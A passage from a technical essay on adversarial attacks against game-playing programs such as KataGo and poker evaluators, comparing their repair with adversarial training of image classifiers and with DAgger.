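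The attacks' shares of the defender's total compute understate how much compute they took relative to the repair. The total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 for the original KataGo network. The original exploiter and the nine rounds of repair account for the other 6,615. The new exploiter that needed the least compute took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the total but 21% of the part that went into the repair.

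### What the repairs achieved

Once an exploiter existed, training a defence against it took relatively little compute. Across the nine rounds, the defender's training took 282 GPU-days and the exploiters' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The final defender was only modestly weaker in ordinary play, about 107 Elo points below the network it started from at 4,096 visits, and still far stronger than any human.

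The repairs also made search more useful as a defence. Against the unrepaired network, the original exploiter won nearly every game at 4,096 visits. The two new exploiters that attacked the final defender won only about one game in 20 with the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues warn that the win rates of such exploiters can jump late in training, as the original one's did, so low rates don't show that the defender was safe.

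The exploiters from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they trained on, probably because they had got stuck on weak versions of the attack. The ninth exploiter later beat all three of those defenders, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier failures were not good evidence that the repair was beginning to work.

A win rate of 42% is below half, so it doesn't by itself show that the exploiter has an advantage. But the ninth exploiter used only 600 visits per move against the defender's 65,536, and it won because the defender made mistakes that an ordinary amateur would avoid. Tseng and colleagues count this as a failure because they also ask whether a human could take over at some point and reliably do better than the program. None of the repaired networks passed that test.

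Humans can also carry out the attacks on repaired networks. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, needed more than 20 attempts to copy the 2023 cyclic attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the larger ring from the 2024 attack, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### Does the network's design cause the weakness?

The cyclic attack also works against several other strong Go programs. All the open-source ones use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local way of counting liberties that fails on large rings. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that, as information passes around a ring, the network could count the same liberties two or three times, making the group look safer than it is.

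Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer. At 32,768 visits per move, the program played at about the level of the best humans. The original exploiter, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. A retrained exploiter won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack.

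The researchers also built a position on a small 11×11 board to see whether the ring itself caused the mistake. Black was winning, but the vision transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced White's estimated chance to 1.7%, which was about right. At 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position correctly.

So this weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, although the experiment doesn't show that every other design has it. The vision transformer had only 16 layers and much less training than KataGo. Training the exploiter, including its original version, took almost five times as much compute as training the program it attacked.

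Combining convolutional and transformer layers has had some success. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a network that alternates the two with a purely convolutional one. On 24 recorded games by the original cyclic exploiter, the mixed network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. They didn't train a new exploiter against the mixed network, and they left other attacks to future work. KataGo's repaired networks did even better against old attacks but then lost to retrained ones.

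### Narrow generalisation, too little variety, or self-play?

Since convolution isn't the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. Two copies of one program can share a faulty method of judging rings, so neither will exploit the other's mistakes. As the vision transformer trained, it became stronger at ordinary Go and also more vulnerable to the original exploiter.

The experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that a network can have this weakness without self-play. Their two networks learned 19-by-19 Go from a million games between strong humans, and the convolutional one still did badly against the cyclic attack. Large rings are probably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples could explain the weakness in both kinds of training. Self-play would then be one cause of that shortage.

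But more examples of one ring do little to help the network with others. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Tseng study, KataGo's developer points out that a ring can be large or small, the group inside can be safe or doomed, and each group involved can have a different number of liberties. Ordinary self-play explores other kinds of capturing races well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over to rings. An exploiter needs only one variant that works, so it gains nothing by finding others.

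The nine rounds fit this account. Each defender learned to beat one version of the attack, and the next exploiter found another by changing the ring's size or position, or the group inside it. The network needed new training for each version, whereas a human who has learned to capture the inner group in time can defend against nearly all of them.

Too little variety and poor generalisation are hard to separate, because a network that generalised well would need fewer examples. The Flying Dagger opening follows much the same moves in the same corner each time, so examples of it cover most of what the program will meet, while examples of rings cover only a small part of the possible cases. A clearer test would be to train one network on a single type of ring and another on many types, with the same number of positions, and then attack both with new exploiters.

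The gift attack also points to a problem with generalisation, but the opposite one. The network seems to have learned a pattern that is nearly always right and to apply it in the rare case where it is wrong. According to KataGo's developer, similar shapes are common in real games and usually harmless, because the superko rule hardly ever affects the result. In the gift positions the rule does affect the result, but the network gives almost the same estimate whichever version of the rule applies. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, which may be why extra search corrects it more easily than the mistake in the cyclic attack.

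Tseng and colleagues propose two ideas that they did not test. The first is to find ways to train varied exploiters with less compute, since producing attacks took most of the compute. The second is to try methods from hidden-information games, including PSRO and the method behind DeepNash, which might discover the cyclic attack during training and remove it.

### KataGo since 2024

The latest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo began releasing a larger, stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. The study therefore doesn't show whether KataGo has become more robust since then. Testing this would require exploiters trained against the new networks, since a network's success against old exploiters proved a poor guide to its robustness each time.

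### What hidden ranges could change

How these results would differ in a game with hidden information is a matter of inference, and the differences point both ways.

Attacks may be harder to discover in poker than in Go. The only randomness in Go comes from the players' own choices, and one of the exploiters built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. In poker, the cards change from hand to hand and a good program randomises its play, so a successful attack can lose many hands and a bad one can win. If the results were as noisy as in the match between the rebuilt DeepStack and Slumbot, it would take about 384,000 hands for a gain of 0.05 big blinds a hand to be two standard errors above zero. An exploiter that knows the program's strategy can reduce the noise by calculating with ranges instead of single hands.

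Each correction might also apply more widely in poker than in Go. A Go result gives one number for one position, while a poker search gives a list of values that can hold for many ranges, as it did in Rock-Paper-Scissors+. CFR also exposes the evaluator to many unusual ranges during training, whereas ordinary self-play in Go produces few large rings.

On the other hand, a poker or Scotland Yard evaluator has to generalise more than KataGo, which failed to carry a correction from one ring to another. It would have to carry a correction across different ranges as well as different public situations. An exploiter can't set the program's assumed ranges directly, but it can influence them through its visible moves, so it could look for a sequence of moves that leads to a range the repair didn't cover.

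Writing repair positions by hand would also be harder in poker than in Go. A Go player can draw a board that fools KataGo and start self-play from it. A poker position needs both players' ranges as well, and if someone guessed them wrong, training might not fix the error that lost the game.

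## Where does the comparison with supervised adversarial training break down?

The nine rounds of attack and repair in Go used a method that researchers first developed for image classifiers, where it has worked better, though far from perfectly. Some lessons from images also apply to games, but the two problems differ in ways that affect how trainers should collect data and judge the result.

### Adversarial training of image classifiers

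An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why slight changes are enough. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m and an attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε in whichever direction does more harm, the total changes by εmn. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and shifts of only 0.01, the total changes by 10. In one test, a classifier of this type had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and 99% after an attack that could change each pixel by a quarter of its range.

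Goodfellow and colleagues attack a neural network by calculating whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the network's loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong. They then shift every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. In adversarial training, the network learns from these altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. For one type of network, this cut the error rate on altered pictures of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

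Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal of such training as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change, S for the set of permitted changes and L for the loss. The maximization finds the attack on one picture, E averages over all pictures, and the minimization trains the network. Mądry and colleagues approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts δ in many small steps that raise the loss and moves it back into S whenever a step takes it outside. The network then trains on the altered picture with the original label.

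In an invented example, each picture has two pixels and one label, either +1 or −1. The first pixel is 0.5 times the label in 90% of the pictures and −0.5 times the label in the rest. The second is always 0.1 times the label. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

| Classifier | Average loss without an attack | Average loss under the worst permitted changes |
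|---|---|---|
| Answers with the sign of the first pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Answers with the sign of the second pixel | 0 | 1 |

The attacker can change the second pixel from 0.1 to −0.1 but can't lower the first from 0.5 to below 0.3. Adversarial training therefore makes the model rely on the first pixel, whereas ordinary training makes it rely on the second.

### Robust image classifiers in 2026

In 2017, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, correctly labelled 87.3% of ordinary pictures and 45.8% of pictures altered by their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each model with the same four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The limit is the largest change allowed to a colour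 value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Pictures | Limit | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Best model without robust training, on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training has made progress on CIFAR-10 since 2017, but an attacker who changes each colour value by about 3% still fools the top-ranked model on a quarter of the pictures. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the ranking may not include the best current methods.

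### The corresponding goal in a game

In a two-player zero-sum game, the goal is

min over θ of max over σ of E_z [ u(z) ].

Here θ stands for the evaluator's parameters, σ for a complete opponent strategy, z for a finished game between this opponent and the agent, and u(z) for the opponent's winnings. The evaluator influences u(z) only through the agent's search, so the opponent attacks the whole agent. The agent's exploitability is the maximum minus the opponent's equilibrium result.

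### What carries over

Both kinds of training search for the worst case and then train on it, and random variation is a poor substitute for that search in both. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on pictures with random noise as large as the attacker's changes. The networks still mislabelled 86% and 90% of attacked pictures, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. Similarly, random moves in self-play rarely combine into a long attack.

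Weak attacks also give false confidence in both fields. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained was right 56.1% of the time under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing only the one-step attack would have overestimated the network's robustness by ten points. Local best response was similarly misleading in poker, where it lost to a program that it could exploit heavily when allowed more bet sizes.

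A model can also overfit to the attack it trains on. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step changes had no resistance to PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-100 with a limit of 8, a network trained on a one-step attack kept 22.7% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks, almost as much as the 23.8% of a network trained on ten-step PGD. With a limit of 32, the one-step network kept 0% and the PGD network 4.1%. Overfitting to known attacks is also the most natural explanation for the nine rounds in Go, where the final program beat every earlier exploiter but lost to new ones.

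The parallel is weaker in the search for better attacks. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered closely with no outliers. This suggests that PGD usually comes close to the worst permitted change, at least among attacks that follow the gradient. The same can't be assumed of exploiters, since in Go three of the nine got stuck on weak versions of an attack that worked.

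### One strategy for every hidden hand

In the image formula, the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker picks a separate change for each picture. In the game formula, the maximum is outside the average, so the opponent has to choose one strategy for all the hands that look the same to them.

Suppose trainers copy the image formula in Rock-Paper-Scissors+ and let player 2 pick the best reply to each hidden choice separately. Player 1 then loses 1 point with Rock, 2 with Paper and 2 with Scissors. By this measure, the equilibrium mix loses 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.6 points a game, while always playing Rock loses only 1. Training would settle on Rock, which a real opponent can beat every time with Paper. If player 2 must instead pick one reply to the whole mix, the equilibrium mix loses nothing on average.

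An exploiter in a hidden-information game should train on many deals and see only what a real opponent would see. These precautions are unnecessary in Go because nothing is hidden from the attacker.

### New positions need new values

A slightly altered picture normally keeps its label, because a small change doesn't turn a frog into a truck. Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to active learning, in which a human labels new inputs that the model selects. In adversarial training, a rule that copies the label of a nearby picture replaces the human.

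Copying a value from one game situation to a nearby one can create the kind of error that training is meant to remove. The equilibrium mix in Rock-Paper-Scissors+ is worth 0. Moving 0.1 of the probability from Scissors to Rock gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which is worth −0.3, so copying the 0 would overrate the new mix by 0.3. In this game, moving an amount d of probability changes the value by at most 4d, so a copied total is nearly right for very small moves. But the separate values that CFR uses can jump, as they did in matching pennies when the probability of heads crossed one half. In poker, changing one public card can turn a winning hand into a losing one.

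Each fooled position needs a label from a new search or from many new games. For DeepStack's training data, labeling each situation after the turn card took an average of more than nine minutes on one processor core. If the search uses the evaluator to score the positions where it stops, the new label can also be wrong. An image attack doesn't add this risk, because the original image's label is just as reliable for the altered image.

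An altered picture can't automatically keep its original label if the change is large. Mądry and colleagues criticise a study that reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7 of its range. A change of just over 0.5 of the range can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label from a grey picture.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust classifiers on pictures that no small change to a photograph would produce. They generated 1,008 images that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, such as a lion for one and a race car for the other, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images matched people about half the time on the images built to split it from another classifier.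 The average had to be half, because exactly one classifier in each pair can agree with a given answer. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to make the images, matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. The classifiers were robust to small changes but did not label unfamiliar images as people do, so anyone who wanted to train on such images would need people to label them.

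### Legal moves instead of a size limit

Mądry and colleagues choose the set S of permitted changes so that an altered picture still looks much the same, and they say that more comprehensive measures of similarity deserve research. In a game, nobody has to choose which attacks to permit, because the rules already allow the opponent any legal move.

An attack on an image starts from a known example and searches only small changes to it. A poker exploiter has no such neighbourhood to search, because it has to find a sequence of bets and the program updates its ranges after each one. Suppose the program models its opponent as betting strong hands with probability 0.9 and weak hands with probability 0.3. If the two were equally likely at first, one bet moves the modelled range to 75% strong, two bets to 90% and three to 96%. An opponent can produce these ranges with any hand, but can't reach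 85% by betting. Changing the program's model of its opponent also changes which ranges are reachable.

Researchers therefore can't report a game program's accuracy "within ε", as they do for classifiers. Tseng and colleagues note that it isn't obvious what robustness should mean for a Go program, and they use three definitions. Under the first, the program should not make game-losing mistakes that a human would avoid. Under the second, training an exploiter that beats it should take a lot of compute. Under the third, the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more during play. The last two definitions limit the resources of the attacker or the program, whereas the image formula limits the change to the input.

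### Steering play to the error

A game opponent has less control over the evaluator's input than an image attacker, who can show the classifier any permitted picture. The opponent can influence the position only through its moves, and the agent's own choices also affect which positions arise.

Suppose a program misplays a certain situation, and the mistake gives the opponent 0.4 points. To set up the situation, the opponent must first make a bet that loses 0.1 points on average. If the program then continues towards the situation 20% of the time, the attack yields 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.02 points, so it isn't worth trying. If the program continues 60% of the time, the attack yields 0.14 points. The same mistake therefore needs repair only in the second case.

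Trainers could attack the evaluator directly by following the gradient of its error over the ranges it takes as input. This would probably find large errors quickly, but many would be at ranges that no game or search ever produces, and correcting them would take up training time and network capacity. An exploiter could still try to reach the ranges that a direct attack finds. The trainers would also have to check the ranges that CFR passes through, including those that no opponent can steer the game to.

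An attacker also has less information when the target is a whole agent. PGD can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, but the exploiters that beat KataGo had no such gradient and had to learn from complete games.

### Repairs that change the positions

When a classifier's parameters change, the attacks that fool it change too, and Goodfellow and colleagues keep generating new ones during training. The original images and their labels stay the same, whereas a game program's parameters also affect which positions come up and with what ranges.

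Suppose a poker program has a strong hand 40% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time. It always bets its strong hands and never its weak ones, so its range after a bet is entirely strong, and opponents learn to fold. After a repair, the program also bets one in three of its weak hands, so its range after a bet is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds strong. If more cards are to come, the evaluator has to rate every later situation with this new range, which never came up in the program's earlier games.

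The repaired program therefore needs new training data and a new test set. The old test positions still have correct values, but they no longer represent the games the program plays. Researchers can use RobustBench to compare an image classifier from 2018 with one from 2024 on the same pictures, but a comparable test for game programs would need a new exploiter for each program.

### Lower evaluator loss, higher exploitability

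For a classifier, adversarial training reduces the quantity that matters, which is the loss under the worst permitted change to a picture. If that loss is small, no permitted change fools the network. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the worst altered picture gives a direction that reduces this worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth enough. Neural networks don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily in the group's experiments.

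In a game, trainers following the theorem would adjust the agent's strategy to do better against the best response. Correcting the evaluator's value for a position is a different step, and its effect depends on the search. Suppose an evaluator for Rock-Paper-Scissors+ can represent only two of player 2's three replies. It computes values as if player 2 will choose whichever of the two is worse for player 1.

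| Replies the evaluator includes | Average error over all mixes | Mix the search picks | Player 1's loss to the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and Scissors | 0.43 | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 1.2 |
| Rock and Paper | 0.27 | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 |
| Rock and Scissors | 0.09 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.6 |

The evaluator in the second row has an average error more than a third lower than the one in the first row, but player 1 loses a third more with it. Conversely, adding 0.5 to every value of a perfect evaluator gives an average error of 0.5, higher than any in the table, but the search still finds the equilibrium.

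An evaluator can be useless even if it ranks the best strategy first. Kovařík and colleagues give an artificial example in which the evaluator subtracts the same penalty from every exploitable strategy. It rates equilibrium play highest, but its other ratings don't show which changes would bring a strategy closer to equilibrium, so a search could find the equilibrium only by chance.

In practice, loss and exploitability seem to be fairly strongly linked once the evaluator is good. Kovařík and colleagues tested networks in three games and found that depth-limited CFR produced strategies with low exploitability if and only if its network was close to optimal. They also expected the choice of loss function to matter, but after trying many, they found it made little difference. Driving the loss close to zero therefore worked in these games, but the table shows that smaller improvements can still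 make the agent worse.

The search has its own effect on exploitability. In an experiment by Schmid, running more CFR iterations in the search reduced exploitability to a minimum, and using more iterations to calculate the evaluator's values lowered that minimum. Kubíček and colleagues trained ten networks on five-card Goofspiel and found that searching two or three moves ahead was less exploitable than searching one move ahead or using the policy network alone. Measuring the evaluator's error doesn't reveal such differences. Schmid calls exploitability "a complex function of the interaction of search and the value function" and describes the choice of training data and loss as an open problem.

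### Is there a trade-off with ordinary play?

Robust classifiers are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design and found average gaps of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Among pairs with the same design, the CIFAR-10 gap was 7.9 points. But in the digit experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training reduced a large network's error rate on ordinary pictures from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

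In the two-pixel example, every classifier faces the trade-off. A picture with the pixels (−0.5, 0.1) could be an unaltered picture labeled +1, or a picture labeled −1 whose second pixel the attacker has raised by 0.2. A classifier that gets every unaltered picture right must output +1 whenever the second pixel is 0.1 and −1 whenever it is −0.1. The attacker can swap these two values, so the same classifier gets every attacked picture wrong.

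A correct game evaluator has no such conflict, because each public belief state has one definite value, however the game got there. The most robust strategy, an equilibrium, is also the best one against perfect play. Let v be the agent's average result when both sides play an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy earns at least v against everyone, and no strategy can earn more than v against an opponent who plays an equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues likewise say that Go has no fundamental trade-off of this kind. The argument about v requires a game between two players with opposite interests, and Brown and colleagues note that ReBeL's guarantees are also limited to such games.

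A trade-off returns when the ordinary opponents are weak. Suppose player 2 in Rock-Paper-Scissors+ picks each option equally often. Against this opponent, player 1 wins 1/3 of a point per game on average by always playing Rock, but breaks even with the equilibrium mix. If player 1 plays Rock in a share λ of games and uses the equilibrium mix in the others, the average gain is λ/3 and the exploitability is λ, three times the gain.

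Limited capacity can also bring back a trade-off. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on strong attacks, the networks gave every picture the same label, although ordinary training could make networks of that size accurate.

A similar thing can happen to an evaluator too small to distinguish two positions, X and Y. Suppose X is worth +0.2 to the agent and Y is worth −1, and the agent can always decline for a result of 0. The opponent's earlier moves determine which position is on offer, and ordinary opponents offer Y one time in 100. If the evaluator gives both positions their average value of 0.188, the agent accepts both. It gains an average of 0.188 a game against ordinary opponents but loses 1 a game to an exploiter who always offers Y. If a repair makes both ratings negative, the agent declines both positions and always gets 0. An evaluator that could distinguish them would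 accept only X, gaining 0.198 a game against ordinary opponents and losing nothing to the exploiter.

The Go program also lost some strength in ordinary play over its nine rounds of repair, a loss that Tseng and colleagues had been willing to accept. Limited capacity could explain part of it, but so could the training time spent on attack games instead of ordinary ones. The result doesn't show that every repair must weaken ordinary play.

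### Hard-example mining and DAgger

Given these differences, one could argue that repairing an evaluator is closer to another method, such as hard-example mining, than to adversarial training. In hard-example mining, a model is trained more often on the labelled examples with the highest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues liken adversarial training to mining the hardest examples among noisy images.

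DAgger (dataset aggregation) is a better match than supervised adversarial training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011 for programs that learn by imitating an expert. A program that learns to drive only from recordings of a good driver has no examples of what to do after drifting out of its lane. With DAgger, the program drives, the expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and the program retrains on all the data collected so far.

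| Method | Source of the inputs | Source of the labels | What changes when the learner changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-example mining | the hardest cases in a fixed pool | already in the pool | which examples are hard |
| Adversarial training of classifiers | the worst change to each picture | the original picture | the attacks, but not the pictures |
| DAgger | situations the learner gets into | an expert | the situations |
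| Repair of fooled positions | situations an exploiter leads the agent into | a new search or new games | the situations, the ranges and the best exploiter |

Hard-example mining leaves out the most demanding steps of repairing an evaluator. It assumes that the position that fooled it is already in the training pool with a correct value. It also selects examples by loss, which doesn't show whether an opponent can exploit them.

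DAgger handles two of the differences well, since it collects new labels for new situations and accounts for how changes in the learner alter the situations it encounters. ReBeL's self-play already resembles DAgger, with the search as the expert. But a search that relies on the evaluator can repeat the evaluator's mistakes, unlike a human driver, whose advice doesn't depend on the learner's predictions.

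The larger gap is that DAgger has no opponent. It is designed to keep average error low over the situations the learner gets into by itself, so a rare failure barely affects the average, even if an exploiter could cause it in every game. KataGo's self-play had the same weakness, because it rarely reached positions with large rings. DAgger is therefore the better guide to labelling positions and keeping the data up to date, but trainers still need adversarial training's worst-case search to find the positions.
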